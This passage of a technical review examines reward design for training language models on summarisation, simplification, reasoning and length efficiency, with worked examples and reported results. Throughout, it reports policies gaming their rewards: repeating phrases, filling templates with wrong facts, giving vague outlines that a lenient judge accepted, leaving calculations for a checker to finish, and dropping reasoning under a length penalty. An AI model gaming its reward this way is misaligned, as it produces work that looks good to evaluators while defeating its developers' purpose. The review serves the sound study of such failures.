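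This fluency score is higher for conventional wording, even among headlines that people wrote. "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" scores 0.75, while "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" scores 0.16.

During training, the policy developed three bad habits, and Laban and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for each:

- It repeated itself. The penalty applies if any three-word sequence occurs twice.
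- It wrote up to the word limit and stopped in mid-sentence. The penalty applies if the summary has no end marker.
- It reused a template such as "X talks with Y about the Z", filling in names from the article and often getting the facts wrong. The penalty applies if the same word appears in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries.

A penalty of 2 is severe, since the finished system's summaries receive an average reward of about 2.65. After training, 2% of summaries still repeated a sequence, 5% had no end marker and 2.5% fitted a template.

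The penalties dealt with these three habits, but other errors remained. One of the researchers checked 200 summaries from each of three systems without knowing which system had written them. Two of the systems, Bottom-Up and Pointer-Generator, had learned from human summaries. The reward column shows the result of applying the formula to the average scores, before any penalties.

| Summaries | Coverage | Fluency | Reward | Ungrammatical | Inaccurate |
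|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary Loop | 0.404 | 0.627 | 2.65 | 18% | 24% |
| Written by people | 0.392 | 0.612 | 2.57 | not checked | not checked |
| Bottom-Up | 0.378 | 0.538 | 2.43 | 15% | 31% |
| Pointer-Generator | 0.377 | 0.508 | 2.39 | 7% | 11% |

The trained policy scores higher than people on its own reward. Among the three systems, those with higher fluency scores write more ungrammatical summaries, the opposite of what the score is meant to show. The comparison is a little unfair because Pointer-Generator copies passages of 25 words on average, which keeps the article's grammar, while the Summary Loop copies about 8 words at a time. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their score rewards likely sequences of words, which aren't necessarily grammatical.

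Laban then worked with another team on rewriting news paragraphs in simpler language. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, combined scores for simplicity, fluency and preserved content. They note that a policy can learn to exploit flaws in a fixed language model, for instance by altering capitalization. They took several precautions:

- The language-model score reaches its maximum of 1 once the new paragraph is as probable as the original. Making it still more predictable earns nothing.
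- A second fluency score comes from a classifier that they repeatedly retrained to tell the policy's latest paragraphs from real ones.
- The total reward is the product of the scores, so a very low score on one can't be offset by the others.
- The reward drops to zero if the new paragraph is shorter than 60% or longer than 150% of the original, or if it mentions a person, place or organization that the original doesn't.

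The cap matters most for perplexity. A loop of repeated text could still get the maximum perplexity reward, but no more than a well-written paragraph would, so a fluent policy would gain no reward by switching to loops.

*The Summary Loop* freezes both scoring models out of concern that models trained together could "coordinate and cheat". *Keep it Simple* trains its classifier alongside the policy, but their goals are opposed because the classifier learns to detect the policy's text.

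Laban and colleagues also trained versions of the simplifier with one score missing. Without the fluency score, the policy wrote fragments with full stops scattered through them, which counted as simple because the sentences were short. Without the content score, it dropped facts. Readers finished a comprehension task 18% faster with the full version's output than with the original articles, and were just as accurate. So a likelihood score can be part of a reward that works, at least with this many safeguards.

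A policy can also do poorly without finding a high-scoring trick, because it settles for an easy option and rarely samples anything better. *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning* (Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim, 2022) trained a policy to shorten a sentence by choosing which words to keep. The reward averaged fluency, similarity to the original and closeness to a target length. With few samples per update, the policy tended to keep the first words of the sentence and drop the rest. This produced fluent text of the right length, but the paper describes the gain in reward as low. The remedy was to draw 100 versions of each sentence and learn only from the best one. That would not help against a loop that has the highest reward, because more sampling would find the loop sooner.

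### Scoring a reference answer after the policy's reasoning

Rewards of the second kind keep the scored text fixed. *NOVER* (2025) trained models to reason about questions whose answers are hard to check automatically, such as open-ended explanations. Each question comes with a reference answer. The policy writes reasoning and then its own answer. A scoring model reads the question and the reasoning, and computes the average NLL of the reference answer with teacher forcing. Useful reasoning should make the reference answer easier to predict.

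The researchers then adjust for length. With T for the number of reasoning tokens,

reasoning perplexity = exp(NLL / (1 + log T))

The reward depends on how each answer ranks within its group, because improvements varied so widely between samples that using this number directly made training unstable. On questions with one right answer, the answer with the lowest reasoning perplexity gets 1 and the others get 0. On open-ended questions, the best of four answers gets 1, and the rest get 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in order.

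An efficiency reward favours reasoning that is both shorter and better. It equals the share of the other answers in the group that have higher reasoning perplexity and also more reasoning tokens. Finally, a format gate checks that the output marks its reasoning and its answer with the right tags. Correct tags earn 1, and an output with broken tags gets nothing at all, however good its reasoning. An invented group of five outputs to an open-ended question shows how the parts combine:

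| Output | Reasoning tokens | Reasoning perplexity | Rank reward | Efficiency reward | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| B | 100 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2.42 |
| C | 300 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| D | 400 | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| E (broken tags) | 250 | not ranked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Output A has lower reasoning perplexity than B but is longer, so neither gets efficiency credit against the other. Both are shorter than C and D and have lower perplexity.

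The scoring model is a slowly updated copy of the policy. Every 100 steps, the researchers move it a tenth of the way towards the current policy. They argue that this doesn't amount to the policy scoring itself, because the reference answer comes from outside the policy.

### Runaway reasoning and one-word reasoning

The researchers removed components and tracked output length. With only the format and rank rewards, training failed. In some runs, the reasoning grew into long, garbled text with broken tags, and in others it shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question.

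| Set-up | What happened to length |
|---|---|
| Format and rank rewards only | Runaway growth or collapse to a keyword |
| With regular updates to the scoring model | Much more stable, but occasional runaway growth |
| With the efficiency reward and format gate | Partial recovery after failures, which kept recurring |
| All components | Stable, in a test of over 200,000 steps |

The researchers attribute both failures to a mismatch between the scoring model and the changing policy. The second row supports this, since updating the scoring model helped a great deal. The effects of the efficiency reward and the gate can't be separated in the third row, because the researchers added them together.

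The formula itself offers another possible reason for runaway growth, one that the researchers don't discuss. Suppose the reference answer has an NLL of 1.0 after 100 tokens of reasoning, and still 1.0 after 1,000. The longer reasoning has not made the answer any easier to predict. With natural logarithms, the two scores are

exp(1 / (1 + 4.61)) = 1.195

exp(1 / (1 + 6.91)) = 1.135

so the longer reasoning gets the better score. (The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but the direction is the same for any base above 1.) The 1,000-token reasoning could even raise the NLL to 1.41 before its score became as bad as the shorter one's.

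This bonus is comparable in size to the differences the method has to detect. The researchers illustrate their measure with a good and a bad response to a medical question, which score 1.406 and 1.516. If the bad response had 100 reasoning tokens, stretching them to about 345 would close the gap without making the reference answer any more predictable. Ranking also ignores the size of an advantage. If eight outputs predict the reference answer equally well and only the best-ranked one earns the rank reward, the longest earns it.

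The efficiency reward doesn't cancel this bonus when two outputs predict equally well. The longer output has lower reasoning perplexity and the shorter one has fewer tokens, so neither beats the other on both. In the example above, the 100-token reasoning would have to lower the NLL by 29% to earn efficiency credit against the 1,000-token reasoning. The gate may do more to stop outputs from growing ever longer, because an output earns nothing if it reaches the token limit before closing its tags. The researchers set that limit between 512 and 2,048 tokens, depending on the task.

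This calculation from the formula doesn't show that the length bonus caused the runaway growth. The bonus is small when the outputs in a group have similar lengths. Going from 100 tokens to 110 is worth as much as a 1.7% reduction in NLL, and ordinary variation between samples may well be larger. The bonus also can't explain the collapse to a keyword, because it favors longer reasoning. Training without the length adjustment, with everything else unchanged, would test whether the bonus caused the growth.

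The formula also doesn't measure whether the policy's own answer is correct. It scores the reference answer after the policy's reasoning, while the policy's answer only has to have the right tags. Reasoning that listed four plausible answers, including the reference, without choosing between them could raise the reference answer's probability from 1% to nearly 25%, even if the policy then picked a wrong one.

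Still, the full system did well on measures outside the reward. The researchers checked multiple-choice answers against a key and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to grade the open-ended ones. Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3%, compared with 31.1% before training and 38.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers.

The alternatives could also be gamed. On WebInstruct, a set of general reasoning questions, the researchers used Gemini's judgement as the reward. With a lenient prompt, the policy learned to give vague outlines that Gemini accepted, and the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. When the reward came from a model trained to check answers, accuracy reached 30.0%, but the policy sometimes wrote only the first steps of a calculation, and the checker finished it and gave credit. *NOVER* reached 36.6%.

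### Self-aligned reward

Another way to stop generic text from scoring well is to subtract what would be predictable anyway. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aligned Reward* (a different team from the one behind JET), score the policy's answer twice, once after the question and once without it:

self-aligned reward = (perplexity without the question − perplexity with it) / perplexity without the question

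They limit the result to between −1 and 1 and add it to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. An answer whose perplexity is 5 on its own and 2 after the question scores 0.6. A loop whose perplexity is 1.4 in both cases scores 0, because the question doesn't make it easier to predict. The same goes for stock phrases that would fit any question.

The reward also favours brevity, although it has no length term. It equals 1 − exp(−v), where v is how much seeing the question raises the log-probability of each token in the answer, on average. The increase is largest when the answer first uses a name or number from the question, and small when the answer repeats it. Suppose the increase is 1.0 for each of the first 50 tokens and 0.2 for each later one. An answer that stops at 50 tokens scores 0.63, and one that continues to 500 scores 0.24.

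A policy can exploit the self-aligned reward by using the details of the question and then stopping. Han and colleagues tested this reward without the correctness reward on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell from 53.0% to 21.0%, and its answers shrank from 765 tokens to 84. The measure rules out loops and padding but is a very weak test of whether an answer is right.

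In their main experiments, Han and colleagues gave the self-aligned reward a weight of 0.2 alongside correctness. The table shows averages on the same five benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, correctness only | GRPO with self-aligned reward | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.4%, 763 tokens | 54.1%, 602 tokens | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1%, 1,031 tokens | 71.4%, 894 tokens | −13% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.9%, 448 tokens | 46.2%, 368 tokens | −18% |
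| Gemma3-1B | 31.8%, 1,866 tokens | 32.2%, 1,017 tokens | −45% |

All four models became slightly more accurate, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and clearly more concise, but only one model's answers became at least 30% shorter. These results don't support the paper's claim of at least 4% better accuracy and 30% shorter answers than GRPO. With PPO in place of GRPO, answers became 26% to 51% shorter, but two of the four models lost accuracy.

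The method shortens answers less than a length penalty does, but its accuracy is higher. Han and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which cut answers to 579 tokens but lowered accuracy to 67.4%.

Their case for the reward also rests on a comparison of six types of answer to 200 maths questions. With a weight of 1 on the self-aligned reward, a correct answer without any reasoning gets an average advantage of −0.04, which they take as evidence that the reward discourages memorized answers. But they trained with a weight of 0.2. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the spread, so the advantages at the lower weight follow directly from the published ones:

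| Answer | Advantage at weight 1 | Advantage at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 1.15 | 0.63 |
| Correct but redundant | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Correct, no reasoning | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Partly correct, wrong result | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Wrong, no reasoning | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Completely wrong | −1.44 | −0.69 |

At the weight used, training would reinforce a correct answer without reasoning, though less than a correct answer with reasoning. It favors concise answers only slightly over redundant ones, which fits the modest reductions in length for most of the models.

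### Rewards for the model's own confidence

A simpler method leaves out the comparison and rewards the policy when its own answer has low perplexity. The reward uses only the probabilities the policy assigns to the tokens it wrote, so it needs no reference answer or check for correctness.

Whether this reward improves accuracy depends on which answer the model already gives most often. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The correct answer is more probable, so it gets a higher reward, and training pushes accuracy on that question towards 100%. If the wrong answer starts at 60% instead, the same process drives accuracy towards zero. The reward goes up in both cases, because the policy is also the scoring model and can raise its reward just by assigning higher probability to the same text.

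Han and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen3-4B, with and without a reward for correctness:

| Reward | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.0% | 765 |
| Confidence only | 55.5% | 1,229 |
| Correctness only | 69.1% | 1,031 |
| Correctness and confidence | 69.9% | 936 |
| Correctness and self-aligned reward | 71.4% | 894 |

Rewarding confidence alone raised accuracy by 2.4 points and made answers 61% longer. The extra length is consistent with the policy padding its answers with predictable text. For example, adding 500 tokens with a mean NLL of 0.05 to a 500-token answer with a mean NLL of 0.5 lowers its perplexity from 1.65 to 1.32. Han and colleagues don't report whether the longer answers were padded, but they warn that rewarding confidence can make a model overconfident and stop it from exploring other answers.

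Adding the confidence reward to a correctness reward did no harm in this test and may have helped a little, though a gain of 0.8 points on one model could easily be chance. The correctness reward removes the worst case, because a confident wrong answer now scores lower than a reasonably confident right one. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by confidence, so training reinforces the most confident mistake.

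## Which reward shapes stop cheap, bad answers from winning?

A weighted sum of quality and cost can give the highest reward to a bad answer if its cost is low enough, even when the quality score is accurate. Developers have tried several other ways to combine the two.

### Two answers under three rewards

Suppose the unmodified model uses 1,000 tokens on a question. Answer A uses 800 tokens and has a quality of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answer B uses 50 tokens and has a quality of 0.3. Their savings S are 0.2 and 0.95. With Q for quality, three possible rewards are

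additive: Q + λS

gated: Q + λS if Q is at least 0.6, otherwise Q

multiplicative: Q × exp(−λE)

where E is the number of tokens above a budget, divided by the budget. With a budget of 400 tokens, E is 1 for A and 0 for B. The table gives the rewards at λ = 1.

| Answer | Additive | Gated | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quality 0.9, 800 tokens | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| B: quality 0.3, 50 tokens | 1.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

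B wins under the additive reward. A would win if λ were below 0.8, but the safe value depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Under GRPO, even a tiny λ can dominate when the answers in a group are equally good.

Under the gate, B gets no credit for its saving, so A wins easily. Under the multiplicative reward, A wins only narrowly, and once λ exceeds 1.10, the discount cuts A's reward to less than a third of its quality and B wins. So multiplying still lets savings make up for lower quality, but the discount is a percentage of quality. Only an answer with zero quality can never win, because its reward is zero whatever the discount.

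All three rewards score a 50-token answer of quality 0.65 higher than answer A (1.60, 1.60 and 0.65). A developer might be happy with that, but the gate doesn't determine which of the two scores higher, because the ordinary trade between quality and cost applies again above the threshold.

Multiplying also requires a suitable quality score. If wrong answers score −1, as in DAPO, a length discount of one half raises their reward to −0.5, so training would favour longer wrong answers. If quality comes from the rise in NLL, the natural positive score is exp(−L). Multiplying it by exp(−λE) gives exp(−(L + λE)), which ranks answers the same way as the weighted sum. For a layer-skipping reward like the one in FBS, multiplying this way wouldn't change which setting wins on a given text.

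### A precedent from network design

*MnasNet* (2018) used reinforcement learning to design image-recognition networks for phones. A controller proposed a network, the researchers trained it briefly and timed it on a real phone, and the reward was

accuracy × (latency / target latency)^−0.07

MnasNet reports that doubling a network's latency usually raised its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. The exponent on latency, w, was chosen so that two such networks would earn the same reward, which requires 1.05 × 2^w = 1, or w ≈ −0.07. The resulting network reached 75.2% accuracy at 78 milliseconds, while MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network, reached 72.0% at 75 milliseconds.

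Under this reward, a network with half the accuracy of another would have to be about 20,000 times faster to earn the same reward. That protection comes from the small exponent rather than from multiplication itself. The researchers chose a product because it was easy to customize, and they expected a weighted sum to work too.

Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, found it hard to hit a target latency with the product reward. They had to run searches with seven exponents between −0.03 and −0.09 to reach a given latency. The rule for choosing the exponent makes this difficulty likely, because if all good networks earn nearly the same reward, a small change in the available networks can greatly change the latency of the best one.

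A one-sided version, with a penalty only above the target, had a different problem. The controller samples from a range of networks, so with a large penalty it stayed well clear of the limit, at about 75 milliseconds for a target near 85. Bender and colleagues replaced the product with a sum that penalizes any distance from the target:

accuracy − weight × |latency / target − 1|

With a target of 84 milliseconds, the absolute-value reward produced networks at 84.1 ± 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 79.5 ± 3.3 for MnasNet's product reward, and accuracy was about the same. *TabNAS* (2022) found a larger difference in networks for tabular data. Over half of searches with the absolute-value reward came within 5% of the desired size, compared with fewer than 1% with MnasNet's reward.

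Adding the quality and cost terms can work better than multiplying them when the developer knows what cost to aim for. This works poorly for text, though, because a model can pad its answer to reach an exact length.

### Gates and budgets

A gate rewards savings only when quality reaches a threshold. In the example, raising the quality of a 50-token answer from 0.59 to 0.60 raises its reward from 0.59 to 1.55. No other quality improvement of that size adds nearly as much reward, so training pushes answers just over the threshold, where a small scoring error determines whether they pass.

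A gate also gives no signal about length when every answer fails. On one set of problems in *The Halt Vector* (2026), a model failed all eight attempts at 17.4% of the problems. With a right-or-wrong score and a gate, a group of eight failed attempts produces no update. Correct answers to hard problems in this set averaged about 7,365 tokens, compared with 2,342 for easy ones, so the gate puts the least pressure on length where answers are longest.

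A one-sided budget penalizes only the tokens above a set length. Shortening an answer below that length earns nothing, so the model has no incentive to cut the last 50 tokens of reasoning. It is hard to choose one budget for problems that need very different lengths. *The Halt Vector* estimated that a single budget would leave about 52% of problems without a useful signal, while setting each problem's budget at the 30th percentile of its correct answers' lengths would leave about 1%. In training, however, the ordinary length penalty beat every per-problem budget, though it shortened answers by only 5.9% and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%.

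Budgets based on the policy's own correct answers adapt to difficulty, but they can end up discouraging good work. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer in its group, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the group is correct and half of those are short, the mean reward is

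p × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75p

Once p exceeds two thirds, the mean is above 0.5, and every longer correct answer gets a negative advantage. This happened to a model trained on maths and science. With the budget at 1,240 tokens, training discouraged valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens, and performance declined.

*Think Twice* proposes removing the negative advantages of long correct answers after subtracting the group's mean. Short correct answers still gain probability, which slightly lowers the probability of longer ones because probabilities must add up to 1. The team devised this fix after training had finished and did not retrain the model, so they did not test whether it would have prevented this decline.

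### Seven designs for one task

The most complete comparison of these shapes is in the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026). The model predicts what a shopper on a phone will search for next, based on recent clicks, purchases and searches. It writes a short rationale and then one search query. The full reward works as follows:

1. Each output gets a quality score from 0 to 1 that combines agreement with the shopper's actual query, support in the shopper's behaviour and the opinion of a judge model, Qwen3-14B. The judge doesn't see the rationale's length.
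2. An output qualifies if its score passes a threshold and it meets fixed rules, such as containing exactly one query.
3. If at least two outputs in a group qualify and their lengths differ meaningfully, a low quantile of their lengths becomes the budget for that input.
4. A qualified output earns Q × exp(−λE), but never less than a floor. Its excess cost E also has a cap.
5. An unqualified output earns Q with no adjustment for length, and one that breaks the rules earns −1.
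6. If the discount would reverse a clear difference in quality within the group, the software reduces it, or drops it altogether.

The last step guards against the kind of trade described earlier. Suppose one qualified output has a quality of 0.95 and an E of 1, and another has a quality of 0.65 and no excess. At λ = 0.5, the better output gets a reward of 0.58, which is lower than the worse output's reward. Reducing λ to 0.38 or less for this group keeps the better output ahead. But this protection applies only to clear differences between outputs in the same group. Many trades too small to trigger it could still lower quality over training.

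The team trained six versions from the same starting model and compared them with the existing policy:

| Reward | Quality | Rule failures | Outputs with explicit reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Ungated additive penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Gate with a fixed one-sided budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
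| Budget set for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
| Automatically adjusted λ | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
| Multiplication and rank protection | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

The ungated penalty worked well only early in training, when quality was 72.8% with a median of 6 reasoning tokens, close to the quality-only version at a tenth of the length. With more training, the policy stopped reasoning almost entirely, and its quality fell below that of the existing policy. Before that, it went through a stage of writing a single token in place of a rationale. Deleting that token lowered quality by 11.1 points, but replacing it with a shuffled one changed quality by only 0.2. The token evidently marked where the query should begin and didn't hold a compressed rationale.

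The gated version ended 9.2 points above the ungated one. This is good evidence that an unconditional length penalty can be harmful, and that conditions on quality and length can prevent this. It doesn't show how much each condition contributes, because the gated version added the gate and the one-sided budget together. There was only one ungated version, so a lighter ungated penalty might have done better.

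The later versions are harder to interpret because each builds on the one before. The last step added 2.9 points and cut 6 tokens, but it both changed the reward to a product and added rank protection. No version used a product reward without a gate. The results table has no error bars, so the 0.5-point gain from adjusting λ automatically could be chance.

The full design's 5.4-point lead in quality over the quality-only reward is also surprising, because adding a cost term can't raise the quality of the best possible policy. The gain must come from how training went, or from chance. Shorter rationales may be easier to learn from, or the quality-only run may have stalled, since its quality peaked at 73.6% before declining.

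The results are limited in two ways. First, the quality figure comes partly from the same judge that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to the judge's preferences, although the team did plan separate checks on the judge. Second, the rationales were only about 60 tokens long and many were unnecessary, whereas a mathematical proof has far less that can be cut. In a separate test, the team measured how much a full written rationale helped the model match the shopper's real query, using ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. The rationale added 0.023 when the shopper's behaviour pointed directly to the query, and about 0.085 in more ambiguous cases.

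### When a long correct answer counts as a wrong one

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a budgeted reward on maths, where a check against the correct answer replaces the judge. For each problem, the software records the shortest correct answer found so far. A correct answer up to 10% longer than the record earns 1, a longer correct answer earns a reduced reward, and a wrong answer earns 0. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model at different values of the reduced reward. The last column is average accuracy per thousand tokens over five benchmarks, which the paper calls "intelligence per token".

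| Reward for long correct answers | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Accuracy per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9%, 12,019 tokens | 81.0%, 4,636 tokens | 7.2 |
| 0 | 7.9%, 1,510 tokens | 43.6%, 314 tokens | 61.4 |
| 0.3 | 16.9%, 2,781 tokens | 70.4%, 651 tokens | 43.1 |
| 0.5 (default) | 28.8%, 5,350 tokens | 82.2%, 1,417 tokens | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 35.8%, 7,557 tokens | 84.8%, 2,343 tokens | 14.7 |

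When the reduced reward for correct but long solutions was set to 0, they received the same reward as wrong answers, and AIME accuracy fell to 7.9%. All four versions gave wrong answers a reward of 0, so that rule alone did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

A gate can stop a bad answer from beating a good one to the same question and still favour a less accurate way of answering, because the policy chooses how to attempt a problem before the outcome is settled. Suppose a long attempt succeeds 80% of the time and a short one 45%. If a correct long answer earns a reduced reward of 0.5, a correct short one earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0, the long attempt averages 0.40 and the short one 0.45, so training favours the short one. At that reward, the short attempt earns more on average whenever it succeeds more than half as often as the long one. With a reduced reward of 0.7 the threshold is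 70%, and with a reduced reward of 0 any chance of success is enough.

Accuracy per thousand tokens ranks the most damaged model first, at 61.4. Like MnasNet's reward, it multiplies accuracy by a power of the cost, but the exponent is −1 instead of −0.07. A model that halves its tokens can therefore lose half its correct answers and keep the same score. The measure is a misleading description of the finished model unless accuracy is reported beside it, and it would be dangerous to use as a reward.

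At the default setting, the method cut tokens by 65.5% across the five benchmarks and raised accuracy by 4.5% in relative terms. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare it with DAPO, the training recipe they started from, at equal compute, so some of the accuracy gain may come from ordinary training on correctness. The shortest-ever record is also a fragile length budget, because one lucky guess can set it permanently and make nearly every reasoned solution to that problem count as too long.

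### The case for multiplying

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, make the fullest argument for a product. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR³, uses

Q / (1 + λ × length / the group's mean length)

They argue that under a sum, the length term affects the advantage with a fixed weight, even when the answers in a group don't differ in quality. A policy can then raise its reward through length alone. With D for the length discount, a product's distance from its group mean is

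Q × (D − mean D) + mean D × (Q − mean Q) − covariance of Q and D

The first term scales the effect of length by the answer's quality, so length should matter little when quality is low. In the experiments, additive rewards lowered task performance at every λ tested, while the product reward kept improving it.

However, multiplying weakens the push for brevity on a poor answer only if its group also contains better answers. If four answers all have a quality of 0.2 and differ only in length, GRPO's division by the spread cancels the 0.2, just as it cancels a small λ, so the advantages are the same as if all four had a quality of 0.9. A quality gate ignores length in such groups, which is a reason to combine it with multiplying, as the RecGPT design does.

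For right-or-wrong scores, Li and colleagues show that multiplying and gating are the same thing. A wrong answer earns 0 either way, and a correct one earns 1 minus the penalty. Their maths results therefore can't show that multiplying is better than gating. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with GR³ and with Arora and Zanette's length penalty, which also applies only to correct answers:

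| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 tokens | 76.0%, 1,349 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 tokens | 60.5%, 1,265 tokens |
| GR³ | 44.0%, 8,760 tokens | 88.7%, 2,405 tokens |

Both length rewards are gated, yet one of them badly damaged performance on the easier benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute this to measuring length in standard deviations from the group's average. Answers to an easy problem all have similar lengths, so a difference of a few tokens can count as a large deviation. GR³ instead divides by the mean length, which doesn't approach zero as answers become alike. *ERR+* (2026) also measures length in standard deviations. It limits the score to between −1 and 1 so that one answer of extreme length can't obscure the differences among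 the rest, but this doesn't stop small differences from counting as large deviations. GR³ also discards groups in which every answer earns the top reward. Under GRPO, a length term does the most damage in these groups, so some of GR³'s advantage may come from discarding them.

The researchers also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five values of λ. The second column shows the share of its correct answers the policy could lose without reducing its average reward if it cut an answer from the group's mean length to half that length.

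| λ | Break-even loss | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30.0%, 16,531 tokens | 83.9%, 5,399 tokens |
| 1.00 | 25% | 34.9%, 6,316 tokens | 83.0%, 848 tokens |
| 0.50 | 17% | 40.5%, 7,923 tokens | 87.1%, 1,705 tokens |
| 0.33 (default) | 12% | 45.2%, 8,381 tokens | 89.3%, 2,214 tokens |
| 0.20 | 8% | 45.1%, 10,174 tokens | 88.9%, 2,838 tokens |
| 0.10 | 5% | 43.2%, 10,759 tokens | 88.2%, 3,419 tokens |

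Accuracy rises as λ falls to 0.33 and then levels off, while answers keep getting longer as λ falls further. The product therefore still needs a well-chosen λ, but the results are fairly insensitive to its exact value. Even with λ = 1, the trained model was about as accurate on MATH-500 as before training and used 84% fewer tokens. The researchers choose λ in a short trial at the start of training, taking the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage.

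Their chat experiments are a better test of multiplying, because a reward model gave graded scores. They tried gates that applied the length penalty only to answers scoring above a threshold, and they tested several thresholds. All of these gates scored lower than ordinary GRPO, and answers became shorter than the original model's. Li and colleagues attribute this to the sudden change at the threshold. The penalty starts there, so an answer just above the threshold can earn less than one just below. Other gates can avoid this flaw. The RecGPT design sets a floor on the reward for qualified outputs, and if that floor equals the threshold, an answer that passes never earns less than one that fails.

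With the product as the reward, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while the length of its answers barely changed (from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens). Ordinary GRPO reached 90.6 and doubled the length. The λ in these chat runs was only 0.00133, which lowers the reward of an average-length answer by about 0.1%. Such a small discount probably worked because GRPO divides by the spread. The reward model's score goes through an S-shaped curve that flattens near 1, so once all the answers are good, their quality scores may also differ by only about 0.001. In that case, the division by the spread would be as important to the result as the multiplication.

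None of these rewards identifies which part of an answer is unnecessary. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a penalty on the whole answer cut length by over 56% but lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 3.9%. Its own method sets penalties for individual steps. Answers averaged 3,486 tokens with the full method and 4,676 when the total penalty was spread evenly over the steps, and average accuracy was 53.4% in both cases.

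### When the quality score is wrong

All of these shapes rely on Q, and some use it several times. Suppose the judge gives answer B a score of 0.7 instead of 0.3, perhaps because B is a popular search term that looks plausible for any shopper. B now passes the gate and, at 50 tokens, gets no discount. Under the multiplicative reward, it earns 0.70 against A's 0.33. Rank protection doesn't help much, because A is only slightly better by the judge's scores.

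The error can also lower A's reward. B now counts as one of the policy's good answers, so it can pull the group's budget down towards 50 tokens. A's excess cost then rises from 1 to 15, and without a cap its reward falls almost to zero. An additive reward would also give B too much, but it wouldn't change A's reward.

For this reason, the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* sets its threshold to keep bad queries out, even at the risk of excluding some good ones. But a stricter threshold leaves fewer groups with the two qualified outputs needed to compare lengths. Groups for difficult inputs are the most likely to drop out, and the policy would then get no guidance on how much reasoning is enough for those inputs.

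## Can the weight be set automatically?

A developer usually has some idea of how much quality loss is acceptable, but can't tell in advance which weight will produce that loss. Several methods therefore start from a target and adjust the weight during training.

### From a weight to a limit

The constrained version of the problem is to make the average saving as large as possible while the average quality loss stays at or below a limit δ. Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique for such problems, adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ that can't be negative:

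average S − λ × (average L − δ)

For a fixed λ, λδ is constant, so the policy that maximizes this expression also maximizes the average of S − λL. That is the usual reward with α = 1 and β = λ, and its exchange rate is 1/λ.

It remains to find λ. Let G(λ) be the highest value of the expression that any policy reaches. For a policy within the limit, the expression is at least as large as the policy's saving, because the bracket is zero or negative. G(λ) is therefore never below the best saving possible within the limit, and the most useful λ is the one that makes this upper bound as low as possible. A small increase in λ changes G at a rate of −(average L − δ), where L is the loss of the best policy at that λ. Moving λ in the direction that lowers G gives the update

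new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average L − δ))

where η is a step size. The weight on quality rises when the loss is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Suppose a controller's loss is the square of its saving S, and the limit on loss is 0.04. The largest saving within the limit is then 0.2. At a given λ, the controller maximizes S − λS², which gives a saving of 1/(2λ). The table shows five updates with η = 20.

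| Update | λ | Saving | Loss | Loss minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.333 | 0.111 | +0.071 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 0.171 | 0.029 | −0.011 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.185 | 0.034 | −0.006 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 2.59 | 0.193 | 0.037 | −0.003 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 2.54 | 0.197 | 0.039 | −0.001 | 2.51 |

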